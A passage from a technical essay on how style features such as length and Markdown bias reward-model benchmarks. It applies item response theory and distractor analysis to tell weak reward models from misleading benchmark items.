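Markdown allows a better test of the formula because its effect is small enough to keep the accuracies away from 0% and 100%. When both answers are detailed and in plain text, accuracy is 66.1%, so q/σ is 0.42. Adding Markdown to the wrong answer lowers accuracy to 49.7%, so the effect of Markdown is also about 0.42. If the right answer has the Markdown instead, the formula predicts an accuracy of Φ(0.84), or 79.9%, and the measured accuracy is 80.3%.

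The effects of detail and Markdown also seem to be additive. If they are, the model should prefer a concise right answer to a detailed wrong one with Markdown Φ(0.98 − 2.75 − 0.42) = 1.4% of the time, or on two or three of the 183 prompts, and it did so on four.

The estimate of 2.75 covers everything that changes between a summary and a full answer, not just length. A full answer contains more information, and some readers might prefer 400 useful tokens with one mistake to a correct sentence, but the answer key always counts the answer with the mistake as worse. The effect of Markdown is easier to interpret, because GPT-4o had instructions to remove the markup without altering the content.

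### Differences between domains

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested 36 models, and 26 of them scored below 50% on the Hard comparisons across the four domains. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall accuracy, 70.1%, but scored 46.6% on the Hard comparisons.

The model's overall Hard accuracy of 46.6%, slightly below chance, is the average of four very different results: 93.4% on safety, 33.9% on chat, 30.7% on code and 28.4% on mathematics. Without safety, the average would be 31%. The mathematics items come from 529 problems, so even if each problem counts only once, 28.4% is almost ten standard errors below chance. Safety is easier because one answer refuses and the other complies, a difference that is easy for a reward model to detect.

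The same formula gives rough estimates of the effects of quality and style in each domain. Normal accuracy gives the strength of the quality signal, q/σ. Converting the Easy and Hard results to the same scale and halving the difference between them gives the effect of style, s/σ. The table compares Skywork's model with InternLM2-7B-Reward.

| Reward model and domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | q/σ | s/σ |
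|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Skywork, mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Skywork, code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| InternLM2, chat | 92.7% | 72.3% | 20.0% | 0.59 | 1.15 |
| InternLM2, mathematics | 75.5% | 71.6% | 67.0% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| InternLM2, code | 76.3% | 50.0% | 22.8% | 0.00 | 0.73 |

Skywork's model does worse on Hard mathematics and code than on Hard chat because it lacks the ability to recognize correct solutions. Its style bias is weaker in mathematics and code than in chat, but even a moderate bias is then enough to bring its accuracy well below 50%. InternLM2's model can't distinguish correct code from incorrect code when the styles match, and its other code results reflect style alone.

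Style has almost no effect on how InternLM2's reward model scores mathematics answers, although it has a large effect on how the same model scores chat answers. A reward model's style bias can therefore vary by domain, so a single test can't measure it. One reason may be that the styles differ less in some domains. A detailed chat answer is about ten times as long as a concise one, but a detailed mathematics answer is only about 1.6 times as long.

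A model can score above 50% on Hard comparisons and still be influenced by style. One model trained on Anthropic's preference data with direct preference optimization (which derives rewards from the policy model's own probabilities) scored 64.7% on Hard mathematics, 50.6% on Normal and 38.0% on Easy. It favours the plainer answer, which is the wrong one in Easy comparisons.

Four reward models in the study can be used to compare training data. They share a 13-billion-parameter base model and learned from 60,000 preferences each, but the preferences came from different datasets. The last column gives Hard accuracy on harmful requests, where the right answer is a refusal.

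| Preference data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Hard, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% | 88.3% |
| Nectar | 61.5% | 55.5% | 45.4% | 70.0% |
| StackExchange | 86.7% | 60.3% | 23.7% | 16.6% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 8.3% |

The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes scored the harmful answer higher than a plainer refusal more than nine times out of ten. Each row is a single training run, so the random seed could explain some of the differences between rows. But the differences are large, which suggests that the preference data can determine whether a reward model falls below chance, even when the base model is the same.

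### Scores in 2026

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on three benchmarks before applying its own correction method. The uncorrected scores, in per cent, vary widely between the benchmarks, though all three concern superficial features.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, all Hard items | RM-Bench, Hard chat only | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
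| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 73.9 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.3 | 19.1 | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.1 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9 | 32.6 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 16.5 | 20.3 | 63.2 |

In the first column, only two of the five models score below 50%, but that number depends on how the scores are averaged. Liu, Miao and colleagues weight every comparison equally, and a third of the comparisons concern safety, where all five models do well. If the four domains count equally, as in the original benchmark, four of the five models fall below 50%, with scores from 37.8% to 46.9%. Leaving out safety puts all five below 50%, although Skywork's and InternLM2's models score 48% and 49%, too close to chance to count as misdirection.

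Skywork's newer model has about a fifth as many parameters as the one that led RM-Bench in 2024, but its Hard accuracy is higher on mathematics (49.0%, up from 28.4%) and code (55.3%, up from 30.7%), where a program can check the answers. On chat it scores 31.5%, slightly below the older model's 33.9%.

Arena-StyleConflict tests the same kind of conflict without any rewriting. Liu, Miao and colleagues started from 140,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers on the Arena website and kept single-turn English conversations that didn't involve code and had a clear winner. From these they selected 1,000 pairs in which the user had voted for the shorter answer, and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown.

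A model that always chose the longer answer would score 0% on this set. Four of the five reward models score between 20% and 36%. With 1,000 pairs, even the highest of these scores, 36.2%, is almost nine standard errors below chance. InternLM2's model scores 50.7%, which can't be distinguished from guessing.

These pairs are closer to ordinary use than RM-Bench, because real users wrote the prompts and chose the winners. But they are weaker evidence against the reward models in one respect, because each correct answer is based on one person's vote. Selecting pairs where that person chose the shorter response will include some votes that reflect unusual tastes or careless clicks. A reward model that perfectly predicted the majority's preference would get those pairs wrong.

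The two tests also rank the models differently. InternLM2's model is the best of the five on Arena-StyleConflict but second worst on RM-Bench's Hard chat items. Skywork's is second worst on Arena-StyleConflict but second best on those chat items. The size of the length difference may be part of the reason, since an answer only 1.3 times as long can qualify for Arena-StyleConflict. A reward model could easily give no extra credit for a difference that small and still score an answer higher for being ten times as long.

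On JudgeBiasBench, all five models score above chance, with averages of 58% to 74%. The part that Liu, Miao and colleagues used covers seven kinds of superficial appeal: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. Its pairs include an answer that the benchmark's builders rewrote. These results show that reward models don't always score below 50% on tests of superficial bias, though the averages could hide a below-chance score on one of the seven kinds.

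All five models have at most 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the largest reward models. The largest model in the original RM-Bench study, Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, had a Hard accuracy of 52.1% on chat, 48.5% on code and 43.0% on mathematics. It had the highest Hard average among the ten models with the best overall accuracy, but its mathematics score is about three standard errors below chance.

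### Low scores that are above chance

Some RewardBench 2 scores look just as bad but are above chance. In the precise instruction following domain, where chance is 25%, the 25 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 33.1% and 55.3%, and many were close to 40%. With 160 items, a score of 40% is more than four standard errors above chance, and even the lowest score is more than two above.

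A model that picks the right answer out of four 40% of the time would win about 64% of comparisons with a single distractor, if the scores of all four answers vary independently and by the same amount. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.5% in this domain, which reflects a weak ability to detect whether an answer obeys a constraint. It scored 28.4% on RM-Bench's Hard mathematics, where it consistently tended to choose the wrong answer.

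The other accuracy-based domains are further from chance. The same 25 models scored 57% to 83% on factuality, 53% to 81% on mathematics, 73% to 97% on safety and 73% to 98% on focus. Malik and colleagues based the focus domain on LLMBar. The AlpacaFarm reward models scored only 21% and 30% on pairs where the distractor answers a slightly different prompt, but Skywork's model scored 96.2% against three such distractors at once.

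Reward models have probably improved, but the items are also easier. The focus domain has no filter that keeps only the pairs existing judges got wrong, and its reference answers don't come from a deliberately weaker writer.

Scores can depend on which model writes the answers, even when the task is almost the same. Zeng and colleagues built a small extra set in which each instruction constrains the wording, much like the instruction-following items in RewardBench 2. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers that met the constraint, and the distractors were the stronger reference answers from the original datasets. Even with explicit judging rules in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 46.6% on these pairs, ChatGPT 28.1% and PaLM 2 19.1%. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took steps to ensure that obeying the constraint did not make the reference answer worse in other ways, so the distractors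 should have less of an advantage in writing quality.

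## Item response theory: telling hard items from misleading ones

A score of 40% on a set of pairs could come from a weak reward model or from items that mislead even good models. Researchers can tell which by comparing many models' responses to the same items, but not from one model's score alone. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models, first developed for school and aptitude tests, that estimates test takers' ability and the items' properties together. Here the test takers are reward models and language-model judges, and a response is correct if the model ranks the reference answer first.

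IRT gives each test taker an ability, θ, and each item a curve showing the probability of a correct response at every ability. A hard item and a misleading item have differently shaped curves, even if the same share of models gets them right.

### Building the curve

The simplest curve comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

P(right) = σ(θ − b)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the formula treats a response as a contest between the test taker and the item. The difficulty b is the ability at which the probability of a correct response is 50%. A model one unit above b has a 73% chance of getting the item right, and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. The probability depends only on θ − b, so adding the same number to every θ and every b changes nothing. Abilities are usually scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1,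 so a model with θ = 2 is two standard deviations better than average.

In 1968 the statistician Allan Birnbaum added the discrimination a, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

P(right) = σ(a(θ − b))

With discrimination a = 0.5, the probability of a correct answer rises from 38% when ability is one unit below the item's difficulty b to 62% when it is one unit above. With a = 3, it rises from 5% to 95%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted such curves to eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each, more than the sixfold difference in this example.

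Both of these curves approach zero for very weak test takers. That is wrong for a benchmark of pairs, where random guessing is right half the time. Birnbaum's three-parameter model adds a lower asymptote c, the probability that an extremely weak test taker gets the item right. Martinková, Netík and Hladká, in *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive ShinyItemAnalysis Modules*, call c the probability of "(pseudo)-guessing". With pure guessing, c would be 1/2 on pairs and 1/4 on items with four answers.

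Able people sometimes make careless mistakes. To allow for this, Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added a ceiling d, the probability that an extremely able test taker gets the item right. The full curve is

P(right) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

and b is now the ability at which the probability is halfway between c and d.

### What hard, noisy and misleading items look like

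The table applies this formula to four invented items, each a pair of answers.

| Item | a | b | c | d | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 52% | 87% |
| Noisy | any | any | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Misleads weak models | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 12% | 55% | 98% |
| Misleads able models | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 49% | 30% | 11% |

Weak and average models guess on the hard item, and only able ones do better. On the noisy item, ability makes no difference, perhaps because the two answers are equally good. Weak models reliably get the next item wrong, for instance because they respond to the distractor's polish and can't detect its error. Able models detect the error and choose the correct answer. If a benchmark has many such items, only weak reward models will score below chance on it.

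The curve for the item that misleads weak models shows that the responses are far from random, but the item's accuracy averaged over the three abilities is 55%, which looks much like noise.

The last item has a falling curve, so more capable models are more likely to pick the distractor. The formula can produce this curve with either d below c or a negative a. Swapping c and d while reversing the sign of a leaves the curve unchanged, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The cause may be a wrong answer key, or a distractor whose appeal only more capable models can detect.

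### Why c has to be free to fall below chance

If c is fixed at the chance level of 1/2, d is 1 and a is positive, the curve can never go below 50%, so the fitted model has to represent misdirection as something else.

Suppose equal numbers of weak, average and able models respond to the item that misleads weak models, and 12%, 55% and 98% of them, respectively, answer correctly. The best-fitting curve with c fixed at 1/2 has a discrimination of about 2.8 and a difficulty of about 0.8, which describe an ordinary, moderately hard item. It predicts 50%, 55% and 98%, so it is almost perfect for average and able models but greatly overestimates weak ones. For the item that misleads able models, the best-fitting restricted curve stays at 50% throughout, so that item looks like noise.

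The two-parameter model leaves out c, which causes a different problem. Its curve predicts that sufficiently weak models will get every item wrong, so it can't distinguish guessing from being misled. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had good reason to use it anyway. Their chat models wrote free answers to safety prompts, so there was no fixed chance level, and adding c improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter on at most one of the eight benchmarks. The first reason doesn't apply to a benchmark of pairs, which has a chance level by construction.

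When c is free, its estimate depends on the responses of weak models, and there may be few of them. If 20 weak models guess independently, the chance that five or fewer get a given item right is about 2%. Across 19,000 items, this would happen on about 400 by luck. A low c on one item is therefore weak evidence that the item is misleading, but the evidence is much stronger if most items with the same kind of distractor have a low c.

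Having few test takers also makes the other parameters unstable. If every model above some ability happens to get an item right and every model below it gets the item wrong, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of the discrimination parameter *a* grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this instability by splitting their 192 models into two halves. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding prior distributions that discourage extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

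### Land and Bikel's fit

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) is the largest application of the four-parameter curve to reward-model benchmarks. Land and Bikel mainly wanted to find mislabeled items, but their five-step fitting procedure can also be used to look for misleading ones.

1. Collect responses from 114 models to 20,986 items. The items come from four benchmarks that compare answers (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) and three multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. Six of the test takers are reward models. The other 108 are language models, which choose an answer and justify the choice.
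2. Drop 1,685 items on which all 108 language models gave the same answer, and 137 on which their most common answer was tied or invalid. This leaves 19,164.
3. Find the well-behaved items. For each item, calculate the correlation between getting it right and accuracy on the rest of its subset, and keep the item if the correlation is above 0.2. This leaves 16,300.
4. Estimate the models' abilities from the well-behaved items alone, with c fixed at chance, d fixed at 1 and one discrimination per subset. A penalty keeps the average ability near 0 and the standard deviation near 1.
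5. Hold the abilities fixed and fit a separate curve to each of the 19,164 items. Now a may lie anywhere between 1/15 and 15, b between −2 and 2, and c and d between 0 and 1.

Fitting all of the roughly 80,000 parameters at once could easily produce a poor solution. Once the abilities are fixed, each item can be fitted separately, with four parameters and at most 114 responses. Fitting in two stages also protects the ability scale, because the correlation test in step 3 excludes 97% of the items that a falling curve fits better than a rising one. These items therefore have little influence on which models count as able. Items that mislead only weak models can still pass the test, because their curves rise.

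Step 5 requires a to be positive, so falling curves have d below c. For 12,357 items, nearly two thirds, the fitted d is above 0.999, so a sufficiently able model would almost always get them right. Land and Bikel also tried different limits on the parameters. Fixing c at chance in step 5 hurt their detection of mislabels more than any other change, so leaving c free matters in practice as well as in theory.

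To test whether the curves describe real regularities, Land and Bikel hid a random 10% of the responses, repeated the whole fit on the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They measured the error by log-loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability given to the actual response. The fit's log-loss was 0.271, compared with 0.339 for predicting each response from the item's overall share of right responses and 0.427 for using one overall rate for all items. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 76%, 71% and 65% for the actual response.

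Knowing a model's ability therefore improves the predictions beyond what is possible from knowing only how often an item is answered correctly. The comparison doesn't show that a single ability is enough, because neither of the simpler predictors includes a second trait. The fit was also worst on the subsets with the most detected mislabels.

### Reward models compared with other judges

Land and Bikel used the fitted curves to test whether a model is better at some kinds of item than its overall ability suggests. They kept the item parameters fixed and estimated a new ability for each model on each subset, pulling it only weakly towards the model's overall ability. They then subtracted each model's average across subsets from these estimates.

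All six reward models did relatively better on preference benchmarks, especially RewardBench 2 and the safety part of RM-Bench, and worse on the multiple-choice mathematics. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 units of ability. On an item with a = 2 and c = 0.5, a model at the midpoint of the curve is right 75% of the time, and an extra 0.2 to 0.5 units would raise this to 80–87%.

This compares each reward model only with itself, so it doesn't show that reward models beat other judges on preference items. The format may also matter. On multiple-choice questions, a reward model scores each bare option as if it were an assistant's reply, which is unlike anything in ordinary preference data. The language models can work through the problem before choosing. Land and Bikel describe the pattern as specialization in a format and say that model size probably strengthens it.

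A similar calculation could reveal a style bias. The fit treated RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons as separate subsets, and a reward model with an unusually strong preference for elaborate answers should have a higher estimated ability on Easy than on Hard. But the item curves already include the style bias of the average judge in the panel. If every judge preferred elaborate answers equally, items with concise reference answers would appear difficult, and the ability estimates would not reveal the bias.

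### Limits of the fit

A single ability parameter, θ, has to cover chat, code, mathematics and safety. A reward model that is good at safety and poor at code gets an intermediate θ, and the fit attributes its errors on code to chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor fitted poorly and explained only 47% of the variation in models' abilities across the eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%.

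The fit also treats the models' responses as independent after accounting for ability, although many models share training data or a developer. Land and Bikel excluded models whose patterns of right and wrong responses had a correlation of 0.8 or more, but the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. Much of that correlation may reflect ability and item difficulty, which the curves take into account. But if responses to the same item still had a correlation of even 0.05 after that, the design effect would be 6.65, and 114 models would give only as much precision as 17 independent ones.

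Only six of the 114 test takers are reward models, so the curves mostly describe how the other language models respond. If all six pick the distractor on an item, its curve will hardly change. Step 2 makes this worse by dropping every item that all 108 language models got right, which removes any item that misleads only the reward models before the curves are fitted.

Difficulty may not carry over from one kind of judge to another either. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries, separately for eight people and 17 language-model judges. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. As a sign of how hard each rating task was, the researchers also measured how far the ratings were from those the fitted model predicted. This measure correlated at only 0.15 between people and language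 models. Reward models may differ from language-model judges in a similar way, so a difficulty estimated from one group needs checking in the other.

A falling curve doesn't prove that the key is wrong. Land and Bikel treated the key of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as correct because people without expertise in the subject can't reliably check it. The key is probably sound, since the set includes only questions that two independent experts answered correctly. Still, the responses to 6 of the 165 fitted questions looked more like a falling curve than a rising one. Weak models seemed to guess on these questions, while strong ones chose the same plausible wrong answer.

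### Adding a second trait: susceptibility

With one trait, a reward model that often fails when the distractor is longer can only be described as less able. Multidimensional IRT gives each test taker several traits. To separate weakness from bias, it needs one for ability and one for susceptibility to a feature such as length. Leaving out c and d for simplicity, a suitable curve is

P(right) = σ(a(θ − b) − ηx)

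where x is how much longer the distractor is than the reference answer, and η (eta) is the model's susceptibility to length. Both θ and η belong to the reward model, while a, b and x belong to the item. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) uses the same kind of model for people, with a target trait that the test is supposed to measure and a nuisance trait that also affects the responses.

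Suppose a = 1 and b = 0 on every item, and x is −1 when the reference answer is longer, 0 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the distractor is longer. Two very different reward models can then have the same average accuracy.

| Reward model | θ | η | Reference longer | Equal length | Distractor longer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and unbiased | 0.45 | 0 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
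| Abler but biased | 1 | 3 | 98% | 73% | 12% | 61% |

The second row is close to FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM's results on RM-Bench's chat items, which were 93%, 72% and 19%. The Rasch model estimates ability from the number of correct responses alone, so it would give both reward models the same θ. A model with two traits can give the second reward model a higher estimate for judging quality. A developer would also fix the two differently, by teaching the first what makes an answer good and training the second to stop rewarding length.

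A hidden second trait can also show up as differential item functioning, where two test takers with the same ability but from different groups have different chances of getting an item right (Martinková et al.). *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tests a safety benchmark for this by checking whether models from one group are more likely to pass an item than equally able models from another. The same test could compare reward models with other judges of equal θ. If reward models do worse mainly on items with long distractors, length is a likely cause.

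Researchers can look for extra traits without deciding in advance what they are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found one they called refusal strictness, which raised models' scores on benchmarks of harmful requests and lowered them on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on the two kinds of benchmark had correlations ranging from −0.67 to −0.77. Susceptibility to length should have a similar effect, raising accuracy when the reference answer is longer and lowering it when the distractor is longer.

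A trait found in this way still has to be interpreted, and it may mix several features. Explanatory IRT avoids this by measuring the items' features first, then modeling parameters such as difficulty as depending on them. For reward models, the feature x could be the difference in length or formatting, or anything else that a program can count. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces the approach from Gerhard Fischer's 1973 model to the general framework that Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson published in 2004.

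### What the responses can't determine

Even with x known, the responses alone don't fix the value of η. Take a = 1, add the same amount δ to every model's susceptibility, and subtract δx from the difficulty of each item. The two changes cancel:

θ − (b − δx) − (η + δ)x = θ − b − ηx

We can't tell from any number of responses whether all the models are biased towards long answers or items with long distractors just happen to be harder, because both explanations predict the same responses. The data do determine how much more susceptible one model is to this bias than another, but not how biased the whole panel is.

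In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a closely related result for judges that compare answers without an answer key. Their model gives every answer a quality score and every judge a coefficient for verbosity, and any change in the coefficient can be offset by changing the quality scores. They confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where changing the coefficient and refitting the quality scores changed the log-likelihood by 0.0000. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. The estimated coefficient therefore comes from the model's prior assumptions rather than the verdicts.

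Matched rewrites solve the problem because a short and a long version of an answer with the same content must share one quality score, so any consistent preference between them must come from length. With 40 answers in two versions each, moving the coefficient up to one unit from its estimate changed the log-likelihood by as much as 172.7. RM-Bench's plain and elaborate versions of each answer could do the same for reward models, as long as the shorter version hasn't lost content that matters.

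The alternative is to use known right answers. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge on LLMBar, combining its score with the differences in length and formatting between answers and fitting the weights to the answer key. On the Neighbor subset, agreement with the key rose from 58% to 86%. This gain is poor evidence that the judge was able but biased, because the right answer is the longer one in only 13% of those pairs. Always choosing the shorter answer would score about 87%, so the correction could have reached 86% without using the judge's scores at all.

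### Has anyone fitted such a model to reward models?

No published study appears to fit a multidimensional or explanatory IRT model to reward models. Several studies from 2026 apply IRT to language-model judges or rewards, but they measure something else.

In most of these papers, the latent trait belongs to the text being judged. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges, treating each text's quality as the trait and small changes to the judging prompt as the items. This shows whether a judge's ratings are stable but doesn't produce an ability score for the judge. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats each criterion in a marking scheme as an item and the answers as test takers. It assumes that the chance of meeting each criterion rises with quality, which rules out criteria that better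 answers fail more often. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) comes closer to measuring a judge's ability, since its test takers are language models that grade students' answers.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, give each judge several parameters, including one for how it reacts when the answers swap places or the instructions become stricter. These parameters measure the judge's susceptibility to how the question is presented, not to features of the answers. The model works without an answer key, so its estimate of which answer is better is the panel's consensus. Ba and colleagues warn that judges may agree "for the same wrong reason", in which case the estimated quality includes their shared bias.

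A second trait is useful only if models differ in it, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama and two other judges favoured longer answers, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model rewarded verbosity, while newer ones sometimes penalized it. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias of at most 0.010 in all 21 judges it tested on one benchmark. It warns against generalizing this result because it used only one set of judging instructions and one measure of length. How much models differ in susceptibility may therefore depend on the set of items.

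### Curves that fall and then rise

The four-parameter curve can either rise or fall with ability, so it can't fit an item on which accuracy does both, as it might on some misleading items. The weakest reward models may respond to neither the distractor's polish nor its error, so accuracy would start at chance. It would fall below chance for better models if they respond to the polish but miss the error, and rise again for the best models if they detect the error.

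Lee and Jo (2026), in *Microstate Response Model*, propose a form of IRT that allows such dips. They assume that each response can have several hidden reasons, and that each reason has a weight that changes exponentially with ability. The probability of a right response is the total weight of the reasons for it, divided by the total weight of all reasons. As an invented example, let luck have a weight of 1 on each side, let knowledge favour the right answer with weight e^(4θ), and let polish favour the wrong one with weight 5e^(2θ):

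P(right) = (1 + e^(4θ)) / (2 + e^(4θ) + 5e^(2θ))

This gives 48% at θ = −2, 25% at θ = 0 and 92% at θ = 2. A rising four-parameter curve fitted to equal numbers of models at the three abilities would give about 36%, 36% and 92%. The fitted curve would suggest that the item misleads weak and average models equally, although the weakest are close to guessing. Lee and Jo prove that a dip requires at least two reasons for the right response, which here are luck and knowledge.

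This flexibility introduces errors. Lee and Jo simulated tests with 4,096 students and 128 items, 13 of which had a real dip. The two-parameter model missed all 13 because its curves can only rise. The new model found 92% of them, but it also found false dips in most of the other items, and it reversed the ability scale in 513 of 810 simulated datasets. Lee and Jo then required higher ability to always make a perfect score more likely and a score of zero less likely. With this constraint, the scale never reversed, and the model found 69% of the real dips (about 9 in a typical test) and false dips in 21.5% of the other items (about 25).

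A panel of 114 models is far smaller than 4,096 students, and in Lee and Jo's simulations the simpler curves were more accurate with few test takers. Estimating a dip for a single reward-model item is therefore unrealistic at present. A more practical approach would be to fit one curve to all items whose distractors share a feature, much as Land and Bikel estimated one discrimination per subset in their first stage. Each curve would then use thousands of responses, though all from the same 114 models.

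## Distractor analysis: which wrong answer is picked, and by whom

Item response theory curves use only whether a test taker got an item right. When an item has three distractors, each error also shows which one got the highest score. Exam writers have long used this information in distractor analysis, which counts how often test takers pick each wrong answer and checks how able those test takers are.

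### Eighty errors on one item

Suppose 100 reward models score the four answers to one item, and 80 of them get it wrong. The table shows two invented items with that result.

| Answer | Picks on item A | Picks on item B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 20 | 20 |
| Distractor 1 | 27 | 70 |
| Distractor 2 | 27 | 5 |
| Distractor 3 | 26 | 5 |

Accuracy is 20% on both items, so right-or-wrong scoring can't tell them apart. A chi-squared test compares the errors with an even split, which would put 80/3, or about 26.7, on each distractor:

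χ² = Σ (count − 26.7)² / 26.7

With three distractors, the p-value is exp(−χ²/2). On item A, χ² is 0.025 and the p-value is 0.99. On item B, χ² is 105.6 and the p-value is about 10⁻²³.

Item A looks like noise. Its errors are spread evenly, and its 20 correct picks are consistent with guessing, since 100 guessers would produce 20 or fewer about 15% of the time. A feature that lowered the reference answer's score would also spread the errors evenly, but it would leave far fewer than 20 correct picks. On item B, something about distractor 1 leads reward models to score it too highly. Only 10 of the 100 models chose either of the other two distractors, so the item is almost a choice between two answers. Among the 90 models that picked the reference answer or distractor 1, 22% picked the reference answer, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

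The test treats the 80 errors as independent, but reward models often share a base model or training data. With a design effect of 10, χ² on item B would fall to about 10.6 and the p-value would rise to 0.005, which is still strong evidence. The same correction would raise the p-value for a milder split of 40/20/20 from 0.007 to about 0.6, which is no longer significant.

### Weak, middling and strong test takers

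An uneven split doesn't show whether a distractor has a misleading feature or is just the least wrong of the three. It helps to know who picks it, so the classical method sorts test takers into thirds by total score and counts the picks in each. According to *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, everyone in the top third, about half of the middle third, and few or none of the bottom third should answer a good exam item correctly.

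The 70/5/5 split on item B could arise in very different ways:

| Third of the reward models | Pull fades: reference | Pull fades: distractor 1 | Pull fades: others | Pull grows: reference | Pull grows: distractor 1 | Pull grows: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (33) | 2 | 28 | 3 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
| Middling (34) | 5 | 25 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| Strong (33) | 13 | 17 | 3 | 4 | 29 | 0 |

Further progress may solve the problem if better reward models pick the distractor less often than weaker ones do, but if they pick it more often, progress makes the errors more common, as on items with falling curves.

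A correlation condenses such a table into one number per distractor. *How Much g Is in the Distractor?* gives the usual formula, the point-biserial correlation between picking distractor D and the total score:

r = ((M_D − M) / S) × √(P_D / (1 − P_D))

M_D is the mean score of those who picked D, M and S are the mean and standard deviation of everyone's scores, and P_D is the share who picked D. A distractor that works as intended has a negative correlation. If the bottom, middle and top thirds get scores of −1, 0 and 1, the correlation for distractor 1 is −0.30 when the share picking it falls from the bottom third to the top, and +0.32 when that share rises.

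Positive values occur in ordinary exams. *Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors With the Item Difficulty Index* examined a test that 400 people took and found that high achievers picked 66 of the 600 distractors more often than low achievers did. Some positive values come from the choice of comparison group. The usual formula compares people who picked a distractor with everyone else, including those who picked even worse answers. Attali and Fraenkel proposed comparing them only with people who answered correctly. In *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, this change raised the share of 635 distractors with negative values from 88.3% to 95.3%. The change matters most for items with low accuracy, where "everyone else" is mostly people who made other errors. On item B, though, the value is positive even when the comparison is limited to correct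 answers. When the pull grows, the models that picked distractor 1 have a mean score of 0.17, compared with −0.30 for those that picked the reference answer.

Exam writers use these numbers to discard distractors. *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* counts a distractor as non-functioning if fewer than 5% of test takers choose it or if it has a positive correlation. Distractors with positive correlations are the ones to keep and examine when looking for misdirection in reward models.

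### Bock's nominal response model

Sorting test takers into thirds is crude, and the total score is only a rough measure of ability. Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability*, replaced the table with the nominal response model, which gives every answer its own curve. The probability that a test taker with ability θ picks answer k is

P(k) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ exp(a_j θ + c_j)

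where the sum runs over all the answers to the item. Adding the same number to every a or every c changes nothing, so by convention each set sums to zero.

The intercept c_k sets how popular an answer is at average ability (θ = 0), so a distractor with a high c_k attracts many average test takers. The slope a_k sets how that popularity changes as ability rises. A distractor with a high a_k becomes more popular among able test takers, and if its slope is higher than the reference answer's, it eventually becomes the more popular of the two. An invented item has one distractor of each kind.

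| Answer | a | c | θ = −1.5 | θ = 0 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7% | 24% | 42% | 36% |
| Popular distractor (high c) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 83% | 64% | 25% | 5% |
| Subtle distractor (high a) | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1% | 9% | 32% | 59% |
| Dull distractor | −1.0 | −1.5 | 9% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

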